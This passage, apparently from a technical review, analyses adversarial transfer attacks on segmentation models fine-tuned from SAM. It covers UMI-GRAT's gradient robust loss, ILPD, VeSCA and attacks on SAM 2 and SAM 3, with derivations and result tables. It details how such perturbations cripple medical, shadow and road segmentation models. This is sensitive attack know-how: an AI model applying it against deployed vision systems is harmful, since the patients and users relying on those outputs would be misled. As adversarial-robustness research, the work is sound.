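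A better argument for leaving out the later Jacobians, which Xia and colleagues do not make, is that a transformer layer adds its result to its own input, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a second term. If that term is small, replacing the later Jacobians with the identity is a fair approximation, and the first-order noise term becomes $\xi_i J_i\cdots J_1$, as in equation 18. The approximation gets worse as it skips more layers, and for noise in the first module of a 32-layer encoder it skips 31. The argument also doesn't apply to networks without these shortcut connections.

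Adding $d^i$ to $d^m$ requires the two to have the same shape. The outputs of SAM's transformer layers all have the same shape, but the encoder's final output differs because a last convolutional stage reduces the 768 numbers at each position to 256. An attacker could treat the last transformer layer as module $m$ and ignore the convolutional stage, or project the intermediate features down to 256 numbers. Xia and colleagues do not state which of these they did, or how many modules they used. Many convolutional networks shrink the grid and change the number of channels several times, so applying equation 18 to them would require a projection at each of those points.

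The choice matters because some workarounds that look harmless would change the loss. For example, an attacker could avoid the shape problem by taking the norm of each $d^i$ separately, multiplying it by $\xi_i$ and summing the results. With zero-mean noise, the intermediate terms would then cancel on average, which they don't do in equation 18 because the noise is inside the norm.

### One draw per step

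$\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ replaces feature distance in the attack loop, and the rest of the loop is unchanged. The attacker runs the clean image through the surrogate once and stores the features. At each step, the attacker runs the perturbed image through the surrogate, weights the intermediate differences with newly drawn noise values, and backpropagates to get the gradient for the pixels. The sign step and clipping follow. The full attack, UMI-GRAT, starts from the learned perturbation (UMI), which Xia and colleagues adapt slightly to the image. Their printed algorithm takes the sign of the current gradient without momentum, but they describe MI-FGSM, which uses momentum, as the basic attack in their experiments.

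The loss adds little computation because the attack already produces the intermediate features in a pass it has to make anyway. On 512 by 512 images and SAM's smallest encoder, Xia and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds per image for UMI-GRAT and 0.32 for MI-FGSM, using one consumer graphics card. PGN, an attack that uses eight samples at each step to find a stable gradient, took 3.96 seconds.

They credit the speed partly to drawing noise only once per step. But more draws would add very little computation, because the noise enters after the surrogate has computed all the features. An attacker could average the loss over a hundred draws and still need only one forward and one backward pass. This would not obviously improve the attack, though. As the number of draws grows, the randomness disappears and the attack comes to maximise the average of $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$.

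### What the loss rewards on average

Xia and colleagues don't calculate this average. The derivation below is not in their paper, but it is short for a squared Euclidean norm. Assume that the noise values are independent of one another, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\Big\|d^m+\tfrac{1}{m-1}\sum_i\xi_i d^i\Big\|_2^2=\|d^m\|_2^2+\tfrac{2}{m-1}\sum_i\xi_i\,\langle d^m,d^i\rangle+\tfrac{1}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i,k}\xi_i\xi_k\,\langle d^i,d^k\rangle$$

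where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The middle sum contains each $\xi_i$ once, so its average is zero. In the last sum, $\xi_i\xi_k$ also averages to zero when $i$ and $k$ are different, and to $\sigma^2$ when they are the same. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{GR}^2\big]=\|d^m\|_2^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\|d^i\|_2^2$$

The same identity holds if each feature value has its own independent noise. If the noise has a nonzero mean, the first term becomes the squared length of $d^m+\frac{\mu}{m-1}\sum_i d^i$, and the second is unchanged.

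This average is deterministic and equals the squared feature distance at the last layer plus a weighted sum of the squared feature distances at the earlier layers. For example, suppose there are five modules, $\sigma = 1$, the squared distance at the last layer is 4, and each squared intermediate distance is 16. The four intermediate terms sum to 64, and dividing by $(5-1)^2 = 16$ gives 4. The expected loss is then $4 + 4 = 8$, half of which comes from the intermediate layers.

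This is why it matters that the paper does not state the variance. With the same five modules, a $\sigma$ of 0.1 would reduce the intermediate layers' share from 50% to 1%, and a $\sigma$ of 3 would raise it to 90%. The number of modules matters as well. If all the differences are equally large and $\sigma = 1$, the intermediate share is exactly $1/m$, which is 8% for the 12 layers of SAM's smallest encoder and 3% for the 32 layers of its largest. (A share of the loss is not a share of the gradient. An intermediate layer that responds strongly to the pixels can influence the step more than these percentages suggest.)

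Taking the square root changes little at a single step, because for a given noise draw the gradients of the norm and of its square point in the same direction and give the same sign step. The directions differ only when the gradients are averaged over the noise.

With the L1 norm, which Xia and colleagues give as their example of a possible choice, the average no longer splits into a final part and an intermediate part. The norm adds up absolute values, so each feature value can be treated separately. Let $a$ be the final difference for one feature value, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the noise added to it, so that $s^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_i (b_i)^2$, where $b_i$ is the difference for that feature value in layer $i$. The average absolute value is

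$$\mathbb{E}\,|a+sZ|=s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-a^2/2s^2}+a\,\big(2\Phi(a/s)-1\big)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. Using the numbers from before for a single feature value, with a final difference of 2 and four intermediate differences of 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The average is 2.33, against 2 without noise, so the intermediate layers account for 14% of the total and not for half. If the final difference grows to 6, their contribution drops below 0.03%. Under an L1 norm, then, the intermediate features matter mainly where the perturbation hasn't yet moved the final features far.

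With only ten steps and one draw per step, the result can differ a lot from any of these averages. In the example with a final difference of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 2, the noisy total is negative in about 16% of draws. In those draws, increasing the total's size pushes the final feature back towards its clean value, so one or two of the ten steps would partly undo the others, though momentum reduces this effect.

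### Two explanations for a gain

If $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ transfers better than feature distance, it may be because of the noise, as Xia and colleagues intended, or because the loss attacks many layers instead of one.

Random noise can help a sign attack by shrinking its average step at pixels where the gradient is weak. If a pixel has gradient $g$ and the noise has standard deviation $s$, the sign of the noisy gradient averages $2\Phi(g/s)-1$ over many draws. This is close to 1 when $g$ is much larger than $s$ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradients are (1.0, 0.1) on the surrogate and (1.2, −0.2) on the victim. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 at both pixels, the average step is about (0.95, 0.16). On the victim, this step gains 1.11, up from 1.0 for the plain sign step, because it barely changes the second pixel, where the surrogate's gradient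 has the wrong sign. On the surrogate, it gains 0.97, down from 1.1.

This works only if the noise is large relative to the gradient at the pixels where fine-tuning has changed the sign. $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ doesn't ensure that, because its noise depends only on the surrogate and is the same whether the owner fine-tuned on CT scans or on shadows. Momentum also weakens the effect by averaging out much of the noise before the attack takes the sign.

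The intermediate features could help even without noise. The gradient of $d^i$ passes back through only $i$ modules, so fewer changed weights can distort it. If twelve slopes each grow by 10%, their product grows by 214%, but the product of the first six grows by only 77%. A perturbation that disrupts the surrogate's sixth layer is therefore more likely to disrupt the victim's sixth layer, and the victim's later layers then receive damaged inputs.

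Work on separately trained classifiers gives this some support. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) reports experiments in which larger disturbances in a network's middle layers generally led to higher transferability. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports that the depth of the attacked layer has a large effect on transfer, and that highly transferable attacks cause large disruptions in the unseen model's intermediate features. The finding about disruption is weaker evidence than it looks, because any perturbation that fools a model has probably disrupted its intermediate features. The finding about depth is more useful. The best layers to attack had features that separated the classes well but were not too closely tied to the surrogate's own output, and one would expect that tie to be closest in the final layer.

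The average of $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ suggests a simple way to tell the explanations apart. An attacker could maximise the squared final difference plus $\sigma^2/(m-1)^2$ times the squared intermediate differences, without noise. If this attack transferred as well as $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, neither the random numbers nor the theory of simulated weight changes would be needed. If it did much worse, that would be good evidence that the noise helps. Xia and colleagues did not run this comparison. Their ablation, which measures the contribution of each component, switches $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ on or off as a whole, so it changes the noise and the attacked layers together.

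### How the loss compares with intermediate-level attacks

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) had already proposed attacking intermediate features. Its attack starts from an existing adversarial image, measures the direction in which that image moved the features at a chosen layer, and adjusts the image to move them further in that direction. Attacking certain layers made the images transfer substantially better, and one could pick a nearly optimal layer without testing on any other model.

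Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, found that the perturbation in this two-stage approach inevitably drifts away from the guiding direction, which can weaken the attack. Their method, ILPD, uses a single stage to search for an intermediate disturbance that is both large and pointed in a harmful direction.

Xia and colleagues argue that $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ and intermediate-level attacks address different problems. On their account, intermediate-level attacks are methods for finding a good direction $v$ in which to push the features. $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ takes $v$ as given and is meant to push the victim's features along it even though the victim's gradients differ from the surrogate's. If so, an attacker could combine the two.

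This distinction doesn't match equation 18, which contains no $v$. A loss that fitted the description would measure how far the noisy total moves along a fixed direction:

$$\Big\langle v,\; d^m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\xi_i d^i\Big\rangle$$

With zero-mean noise, the average of this expression is $\langle v, d^m\rangle$. The intermediate features drop out, so only the noise could explain a gain. Likewise, Equations 16 and 17 both average to the surrogate's ordinary gradient. Only the norm, which counts movement in every direction as progress, rewards disturbing intermediate layers. The loss Xia and colleagues describe would therefore not be an intermediate-level attack on average, although the one they define is.

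The earlier attacks target a chosen layer, and their objectives depend on the direction of the disturbance there. The squared version of $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, on average, weights all intermediate layers equally and treats all directions the same. This makes it a cruder intermediate-level attack than ILPD, but the attacker doesn't have to choose a layer, and without a task loss has little basis for judging which directions are harmful anyway.

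Xia and colleagues also computed perturbations for CT scans on SAM and on the medical victim itself, and compared the two by cosine similarity. They did this for MI-FGSM, ILPD and their own attack, and conclude that $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ reduces the deviation. Comparing finished perturbations is a better test than comparing gradients because it includes the effect of the sign function. However, both explanations predict this result. Noise could make the attack rely on pixels where the two models agree, and so could attacking earlier layers, where the models have had less chance to diverge. Starting both runs from the same learned perturbation would also raise the similarity, and the paper does not specify the starting point for this comparison.

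The accuracy scores bear on the claim that the methods are complementary:

| Attack | Medical victim: Dice overlap (lower = stronger attack) | Shadow victim: error rate (higher = stronger attack) | Camouflage victim, CAMO images: structural similarity (lower = stronger attack) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.847 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.331 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.310 |
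| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.329 |
| UMI-GRAT with ILPD | 3.52 | 15.56 | 0.321 |

Combining UMI-GRAT with ILPD worked better than either method alone on the medical and shadow victims. This fits the paper's claim, although UMI-GRAT alone left the medical victim with so little accuracy that the combination could hardly lower it further. On the CAMO images, ILPD did better alone than in combination. UMI-GRAT also includes a learned starting perturbation, so the rows that contain it do not isolate the effect of $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$.

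ILPD's far worse results on the first two victims don't rule out intermediate features as the explanation, even though ILPD attacks them too. It differs from $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ in more than its lack of noise, because it concentrates on an intermediate level and seeks a particular direction there. It is also somewhat unclear how Xia and colleagues ran ILPD. They attribute its running time of 0.66 seconds to the extra steps it needs to find its guiding direction, for example ten steps of MI-FGSM. That sounds like the older two-stage attacks, which Li and colleagues designed ILPD to replace.

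*Adversarial Transfer Attacks on Weak Block of SAM Downstream Models* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2025) later brought the two ideas closer together. It uses feature similarity to find the most vulnerable module in SAM's encoder, attacks that module, and adds a gradient robust loss. It reports improvements over baseline methods on medical, shadow and camouflage victim models. If its gradient robust loss has the form of equation 18, the loss already attacks the intermediate layers on average, and targeting the weakest module amounts to giving one of those layers more weight.

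## What the loss gained on models derived from SAM

Xia and colleagues tested their attack on three models fine-tuned from SAM. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ to MI-FGSM left the medical model almost unable to find organs and nearly doubled the shadow model's error, but it made little difference on the camouflage model. A second group later repeated the shadow and camouflage tests with similar results. It is much less clear why the loss helped, because these models differ from SAM in both their weights and the images they handle.

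### The learned starting perturbation

The full attack, UMI-GRAT, combines $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ with universal meta-initialisation (UMI), so its scores reflect both. UMI builds on universal perturbations, single patterns that damage a model's output on most images. Xia and colleagues reasoned that such a pattern exploits a weakness in the model itself that may survive fine-tuning, and that it would be a good starting point for attacking any particular image.

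They learned the pattern on SAM's largest encoder from the 20,000 images. The procedure adjusts two copies of the current pattern $\delta$. One copy, $\tilde\delta_1$, takes five sign steps that increase the feature distance. The other, $\tilde\delta_2$, receives the smallest change that pushes the feature distance above a set threshold. The pattern then moves towards both copies:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \frac{\eta}{2}\big[(\tilde\delta_1-\delta)+(\tilde\delta_2-\delta)\big]$$

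This rule comes from Reptile, a method for learning starting points that a few further steps can improve. With $\eta = 1$, the value they used, the new pattern is the average of the two copies. They ran seven rounds.

Before attacking a particular image, they adapt the pattern with one sign step of size 4. The aim is to bring the image's average features closer to those of natural photographs. (The printed algorithm adds the sign of this distance's gradient, which would push them further apart, so the released code presumably subtracts it.)

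The attack can erase the learned pattern it starts from, because ten steps of size 2 can move a pixel from −10 to +10, the full range that a budget of 10 allows. How much of the pattern remains at the end therefore depends on the loss used to compute the steps.

### Scores on the three victims

For the medical model, the main score is the Dice measure, averaged over organs:

$$\text{Dice} = 100\cdot\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

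Here $A$ is the set of pixels that the model assigns to an organ and $B$ is the set that actually belongs to it. Xia and colleagues also report the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point on either outline to the nearest point on the other.

For the shadow model, the score is an error rate that gives shadow and non-shadow pixels equal weight:

$$\text{BER} = 100\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{shadow pixels found}}{\text{all shadow pixels}}+\frac{\text{other pixels left unmarked}}{\text{all other pixels}}\right)\right)$$

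A perfect model scores 0. A model that marks nothing as shadow scores 50, because it gets every shadow pixel wrong and every other pixel right.

The camouflage model has two scores. Mean absolute error is the average difference per pixel between the predicted map and the true mask, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity measures how well the predicted shape matches the true one, and 1 is a perfect match. The camouflage images come from three datasets, COD10K, CAMO and CHAMELEON.

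On the medical model, UMI-GRAT cut the Dice score from 81.88 to 5.22. BSR, the strongest competing attack, cut it only to 25.7. BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of the image before computing each gradient. The Hausdorff distance rose from 20.64 on clean scans to 94.48 under BSR and 111.87 under UMI-GRAT, so what little the model still marked was mostly in the wrong place.

The shadow model's error rose from 1.43 to 5.20 under BSR, again the best competing method, and to 12.46 under UMI-GRAT. The relative gain is large, but the damage is much milder than on the medical model. At 12.46, the model still classifies about 87.5% of pixels correctly, averaged over shadow and non-shadow areas.

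The attacks performed almost equally on camouflage. On COD10K, UMI-GRAT's mean absolute error was 0.248 and ILPD's was 0.245. Xia and colleagues describe their attack as the best on COD10K and CHAMELEON, but on CHAMELEON it was best only by mean absolute error. ILPD reduced structural similarity slightly more there, to 0.327 compared with 0.332 for UMI-GRAT.

They also combined UMI-GRAT with each rival. Besides BSR, ILPD and PGN, the rivals included DMI-FGSM, which randomly alters the input at each step. Each cell below gives the result for the rival alone, then for the combination.

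| Attack | Medical Dice (lower = stronger attack) | Shadow error (higher = stronger) | COD10K mean absolute error (higher = stronger) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 → 5.28 | 4.39 → 5.48 | 0.134 → 0.198 |
| BSR | 25.7 → 3.61 | 5.20 → 7.00 | 0.146 → 0.219 |
| PGN | 43.15 → 9.62 | 5.16 → 33.98 | 0.230 → 0.262 |
| ILPD | 33.65 → 3.52 | 4.40 → 15.56 | 0.245 → 0.263 |
| UMI-GRAT alone | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.248 |

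Xia and colleagues call UMI-GRAT a plug-and-play addition to other attacks, and every other attack in the table did better with it than without it. But on the shadow model, UMI-GRAT was much weaker when combined with either of the two attacks that alter the input than when used alone. Adding DMI-FGSM cut the error from 12.46 to 5.48, and adding BSR cut it to 7.00.

The camouflage column suggests a partial explanation. DMI-FGSM and BSR did worse there than plain MI-FGSM, which scored 0.214. Altering the input keeps an attack from fitting the surrogate too closely, but a close fit helps when the victim is almost the same model. This doesn't explain the result on the shadow model, where the two models differ more. Perhaps the alterations disturb the learned starting pattern, which depends on exact pixel positions, but no experiment tests this.

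### What the loss contributed without the learned start

The ablation adds UMI and $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ separately to MI-FGSM and to PGN. The rows that combine UMI and $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ come from the main results. Camouflage error is the mean absolute error on COD10K, multiplied by 100.

| Basic attack | Addition | Medical Dice | Shadow error | Camouflage error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | None | 40.83 | 4.31 | 21.41 |
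| MI-FGSM | UMI | 37.54 | 4.72 | 24.74 |
| MI-FGSM | $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ | 6.34 | 8.07 | 21.78 |
| MI-FGSM | Both | 5.22 | 12.46 | 24.8 |
| PGN | None | 43.15 | 5.16 | 23.04 |
| PGN | UMI | 41.13 | 6.46 | 27.68 |
| PGN | $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ | 15.51 | 10.36 | 24.10 |
| PGN | Both | 9.62 | 33.98 | 26.2 |

On the medical model, adding $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ to MI-FGSM lowered the Dice score by a further 34.5 points, and the full attack lowered it by only 1.1 points more. This is the strongest evidence for the loss. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ to PGN also gave a large gain, but the result was still weaker than MI-FGSM with $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, which needs much less compute.

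The camouflage result is the opposite. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ to MI-FGSM raised the error by only 0.37, while adding UMI raised it by 3.33. Adding $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ to an attack that already used UMI made almost no difference with MI-FGSM (24.74 to 24.8) and weakened the attack with PGN (27.68 to 26.2).

On the shadow model, UMI and $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ together raised the error by more than the sum of their separate gains. With MI-FGSM, UMI alone raised it by 0.41 and $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ alone by 3.76, but together they raised it by 8.15, from 4.31 to 12.46. This is about twice the sum, so the full rise can't be credited to $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ alone. With PGN, the combined gain of 28.82 was more than four times the sum.

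One possible reason is that $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ preserves more of the learned starting point. Its noise can flip the sign of a weak gradient from one step to the next, so pixels with weak gradients tend to stay near their starting values. Under plain feature distance, the same pixels may move steadily away. Measuring how much of the UMI pattern remains in the finished perturbations could test this.

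Xia and colleagues conclude that $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ helps most when the victim's task and images differ greatly from SAM's, and that UMI helps most when the victim is close to SAM. Their feature measurements fit this conclusion. On the medical and shadow victims, UMI-GRAT lost only a little of the feature distance it had produced in SAM, whereas MI-FGSM lost much of it. On the camouflage model, neither attack lost much, so $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ had little to correct. Their cosine-similarity comparison covers only CT scans. The same comparison would be useful for camouflage, where the similarity should already be high without $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$.

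### Seeds, images and encoder sizes

To check whether the results depended on chance, Xia and colleagues ran ten attacks with five random seeds each on a subset of the images. The medical Dice score averaged 2.01 under UMI-GRAT, with a standard deviation of 0.28, and 27.19 under the best rival. The shadow error was 10.10 under UMI-GRAT, also with a standard deviation of 0.28, and 3.05 under MI-FGSM. Random variation can't account for gaps this large.

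The choice of images mattered more than the seed. On the COD10K subset, UMI-GRAT's mean absolute error was 0.40 and ILPD's was 0.25, although they were almost tied on the full set. Combining UMI-GRAT with PGN raised the shadow error to 33.98 on the full set, but to an average of only 16.41 on the subset. Small differences between attacks on camouflage therefore mean little, and the 33.98 may depend heavily on particular images.

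The seeds also don't measure how much the results depend on the victim model. Xia and colleagues tested only one medical model, one shadow model and one camouflage model. A medical model trained on other scans or for longer might resist the attack better or worse. They list testing only SAM and its descendants as a limitation.

UMI-GRAT takes only slightly longer to run than MI-FGSM, but this excludes the time needed to learn the UMI pattern. An attacker can reuse the pattern after learning it once.

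A separate experiment used the three sizes of the original SAM as surrogates and victims, with 500 images from SAM's training set. The scores are mean average precision, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Victim | MI-FGSM | UMI-GRAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest (ViT-B) | Middle (ViT-L) | 14.17 | 3.67 |
| Smallest | Largest (ViT-H) | 24.20 | 8.43 |
| Middle | Smallest | 14.18 | 16.41 |
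| Middle | Largest | 16.42 | 18.12 |
| Largest | Smallest | 21.74 | 18.50 |
| Largest | Middle | 15.58 | 10.00 |

UMI-GRAT did better than MI-FGSM against both victim models when the surrogate was the smallest or largest of the three, but worse when it was the middle one. Xia and colleagues describe the worse result as a slight reduction and don't explain it.

The improvement from 24.20 to 8.43 may partly reflect information the attacker had from the victim's own weights. They learned the UMI pattern on the largest encoder, which is the victim in that row, and their set-up implies that they used the same pattern here. The attacker would have had the same advantage when attacking the largest model from the middle surrogate, which makes UMI-GRAT's failure there more surprising.

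### VeSCA and an independent measurement

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack (VeSCA) and compares it with UMI-GRAT. VeSCA looks for a region of harmful perturbations instead of a single one, on the theory that a region is more likely to overlap with the perturbations that harm the victim model.

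The region consists of simplices. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of a few corner points, so three corners give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron. In VeSCA, each corner $x_m$ is a perturbed copy of the image, and every point of the simplex has the form

$$x_{adv}=\sum_{m}\omega_m x_m,\qquad \omega_m\ge 0,\quad \sum_m\omega_m=1$$

The attack uses four simplices with four corners each. It first computes one corner with MI-FGSM. It gets a starting corner for each of the other simplices by cutting the perturbed image into patches, then rotating and rearranging them. It then adds the remaining corners one at a time. It starts each new corner at the average of the existing ones and moves it to increase the feature distance, averaged over random points in the simplex. From the third corner onwards, the objective also rewards a larger volume, which keeps the corners from bunching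 together. The final adversarial image is a random point from one of the finished simplices.

Qin and colleagues also had to deal with images unlike those that SAM was trained on. For the first corner, they therefore maximise

$$\|E_s(x+\delta)-E_s(x)\|_1-\|E_s(x+\delta)-\bar e\|_1$$

where $\bar e$ is the average of SAM's features over 40 images from its training set. They call this domain re-adaptation. UMI-GRAT's single adaptation step has a similar aim, but VeSCA pursues it through all ten steps that produce the first corner.

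The experiments used the attack settings from Xia and colleagues and added two victim models. SAM-Road extracts road networks from satellite images and is scored by recall, the percentage of the true network it finds. Grounded SAM segments objects named in text and is scored by mean average precision.

| Attack | Shadow error (higher = stronger attack) | CAMO mean absolute error (higher = stronger) | Road recall (lower = stronger) | Grounded SAM precision (lower = stronger) |
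| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.01 | 0.070 | 67.91 | 51.26 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.01 | 0.249 | 34.15 | 42.11 |
| BSR | 4.99 | 0.187 | 28.62 | 36.14 |
| ILPD | 4.60 | 0.312 | 30.13 | 40.55 |
| MANDA | 4.26 | 0.297 | 29.52 | 32.26 |
| UMI-GRAT | 11.96 | 0.307 | 22.96 | 32.84 |
| VeSCA | 13.23 | 0.320 | 20.05 | 28.93 |

The shadow result replicated well. Qin and colleagues had a competing method and so no reason to favor UMI-GRAT, but they measured its error at 11.96, close to the original 12.46 and more than twice that of any other earlier attack. UMI-GRAT was also the strongest earlier attack on SAM-Road, and on camouflage it was again close to its rivals. Qin and colleagues left the medical model out of their main comparison, so it does not repeat the experiment in which $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ gained most.

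VeSCA beat UMI-GRAT on every victim model. The "12.7%" improvement in the abstract is relative, and on road recall it equals 2.9 points. VeSCA also does far more computation, since it optimises up to sixteen corners with ten iterations each. Qin and colleagues measured 1.07 seconds per image-iteration for VeSCA and 0.48 for UMI-GRAT, and suggest spreading the four simplices over four graphics cards. They did not test whether UMI-GRAT would match VeSCA if given the same computing time.

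Their ablation on the shadow model measures the effect of the first corner:

| Version of VeSCA | Shadow error |
| --- | --- |
| BSR augmentation, no re-adaptation | 6.012 |
| Patch rotation, no re-adaptation | 6.258 |
| UMI pattern as the start | 10.763 |
| Domain re-adaptation | 11.517 |
| Domain re-adaptation and patch rotation | 13.228 |

Domain re-adaptation nearly doubled the error, from 6.012 to 11.517. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper describes the 11.517 run as using BSR augmentation in one place and plain MI-FGSM in another. The result was stable once the attack averaged over 40 or more training images.

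VeSCA with UMI reached a shadow error of 10.763 without $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$, so an attack does not need that loss to severely damage the shadow model. In the original ablation, UMI alone had raised the error only from 4.31 to 4.72. VeSCA's geometry may explain the better result. Ten steps of MI-FGSM can overwrite a starting pattern, but a random point in a four-cornered simplex gives each corner a quarter of the weight on average. When the starting pattern is a corner, some of it therefore remains in the final image.

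Qin and colleagues attribute the gain from re-adaptation to correcting misleading gradients on unfamiliar images. Their formula allows a simpler explanation. Consider a single feature with clean value $c$, average value $e$ over SAM's training images, and perturbed value $a$. Its contribution to the objective is $|a-c|-|a-e|$. If $c=0$ and $e=4$, this is −4 when $a$ is below 0, rises steadily as $a$ goes from 0 to 4, and stays at 4 above that. The objective therefore increases as each feature moves from its clean value to the average, but not beyond.

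The new term changes the attack's goal from moving the features as far as possible to making them resemble those of an average photograph. An average over 40 unrelated photographs contains almost no information about where the shadows are in the attacked image, so a decoder that receives similar features will probably fail even if the gradients were never misleading. A comparison with another uninformative target, such as the average features of the shadow images themselves, would show whether SAM's training data matters.

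### Changed weights or unfamiliar images

$\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ is supposed to help because fine-tuning has changed the victim's weights. Its largest gain came on CT scans, which are the least like SAM's training images. UMI-GRAT also did well on SAM-Road, which works on satellite images. The loss gained nothing on camouflage photographs, which are the most like SAM's training images. One could predict this pattern from how closely the images resemble SAM's training data, without knowing anything about the weights.

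The feature measurements are some evidence that weights matter. MI-FGSM moved SAM's own features far even on the medical and shadow images, so unfamiliar images alone did not weaken the attack. Since the victim models received the same perturbed images, the change in weights must have caused the drop in the attack's effect.

But the two causes are hard to separate even in principle, because the effect of a weight change depends on the image. Training on CT scans changes a model's response to CT scans in particular, and the same weight change might hardly affect its response to a photograph of a street. The three victim models also differ in other ways, such as task and length of training, so three results are too few to tell the possible explanations apart.

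Zhang and Liu's existing version of the medical model with SAM's encoder frozen would be a suitable control, because it handles the same scans and organs but its encoder has exactly the surrogate's weights. If $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ still beat plain feature distance by a wide margin on this version, the reason could not be that its perturbations survive weight changes. If the advantage vanished, that would strongly support the theory. Xia and colleagues did not run this test. The opposite control would be a model fine-tuned heavily on ordinary photographs, so that its weights change a lot but the images are familiar.

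Grounded SAM comes close to being the frozen-encoder control. Qin and colleagues write that their victim models include original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned SAM encoders, but they don't say which model has which. The shadow and camouflage models have adapters. Grounded SAM, which they use without any training on the test data, almost certainly has the original encoder, which leaves SAM-Road as the fully fine-tuned one.

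If so, fine-tuning had not changed the encoder, yet UMI-GRAT still lowered precision to 32.84, against 42.11 for MI-FGSM. Its advantage of more than nine points must come from something other than the perturbations' ability to survive fine-tuning. MANDA, which samples perturbations from a learned normal distribution and does not account for changes in the weights, lowered precision slightly further, to 32.26.

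MI-FGSM cut SAM's precision to between 1 and 2 when Xia and colleagues attacked each size with its own weights, so it is odd that Grounded SAM kept most of its precision. Grounded SAM uses a separate detector to find the named objects and passes their boxes to SAM, and good boxes may let SAM draw passable masks from damaged features. Alternatively, the surrogate may have been a different size of SAM from the one inside Grounded SAM, in which case the weights did differ, but not because of fine-tuning. The UMI-GRAT score also reflects the use of UMI, so the gain may not come from $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$.

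### Attacks on SAM 2 and SAM 3

SAM's successors are SAM 2, which follows objects through video by storing features from earlier frames, and SAM 3, which finds every object that matches a short text phrase. Of five attacks from 2025 and 2026 on these models, only one uses UMI-GRAT or a version of it as a baseline.

That exception is *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, in which Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) adapted several earlier attacks, including one they list as GRAT, to produce a single perturbation for all images. They learned each perturbation from 100 training images with a budget of 8 and tested it on five datasets. GRAT reduced SAM 3's average precision on masks from 59.43 on clean images to 21.76, while the next-best baseline reduced it only to 47.54. Their own attack, which also targets SAM 3's confidence scores and the shapes of its masks, reduced it to 18.73.

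Wang and colleagues computed and tested the perturbations on the same SAM 3 weights, so GRAT's strength in this comparison must come from something other than robustness to weight changes. One likely explanation is that GRAT damages image features directly, since removing the feature term from the team's own attack weakened it more than removing any other term. This fits the view that $\mathcal{L}_{GR}$ works partly by attacking many layers instead of by simulating fine-tuning, although the team did not test the loss's parts separately.

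GRAT's lead over the other baselines may depend on how Wang and colleagues trained those baselines. In their tests, UAP-SAM2, an attack designed for SAM 2, lowered SAM 3's average precision only from 59.43 to 56.82. But in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the same attack cut SAM 3's average overlap with the true masks on images from 81.65% to 11.58%. They used a budget of 10 and trained on 1,500 frames for 15 passes, whereas Wang and colleagues made only one pass through their 100 images. The two papers also use different measures, but a gap this wide suggests that Wang and colleagues trained some baselines too little. Zhou, Hu and colleagues cite UMI-GRAT as related work but do not include it among the five attacks they compare with their own.

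The papers on attacking SAM 2 also leave out UMI-GRAT. *Robust SAM* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares its attack only with attacks built for one type of prompt, either a click or a box. With a budget of 16, its attack succeeded on 60.2% of images from COCO, a standard photograph collection, against SAM and on 32.8% against SAM 2. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces UAP-SAM2, tests seven earlier attacks but not UMI-GRAT. It reports that the DarkSAM attack reduced SAM's segmentation score by 98.25% but SAM 2's by only 22.26%. Because attacks can be so much weaker against SAM 2, UMI-GRAT's results on SAM are a poor guide to its performance on SAM 2.

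Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, compared their attack on SAM 2 with nine others, but again not with UMI-GRAT. They did test transfer to trackers that other researchers had built on SAM 2. When they perturbed only the first frame of a video, tracking quality was between 0.076 and 0.192 on models they had not used to compute the perturbation, compared with 0.836 for unattacked SAM 2. But these trackers are all based on the same large version of SAM 2 and differ mainly in how they handle memory and motion. None of the five papers tests an attack on a model whose owner fine-tuned the encoder of SAM 2 or SAM 3 for a new task.

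## Making the perturbation withstand simulated weight changes

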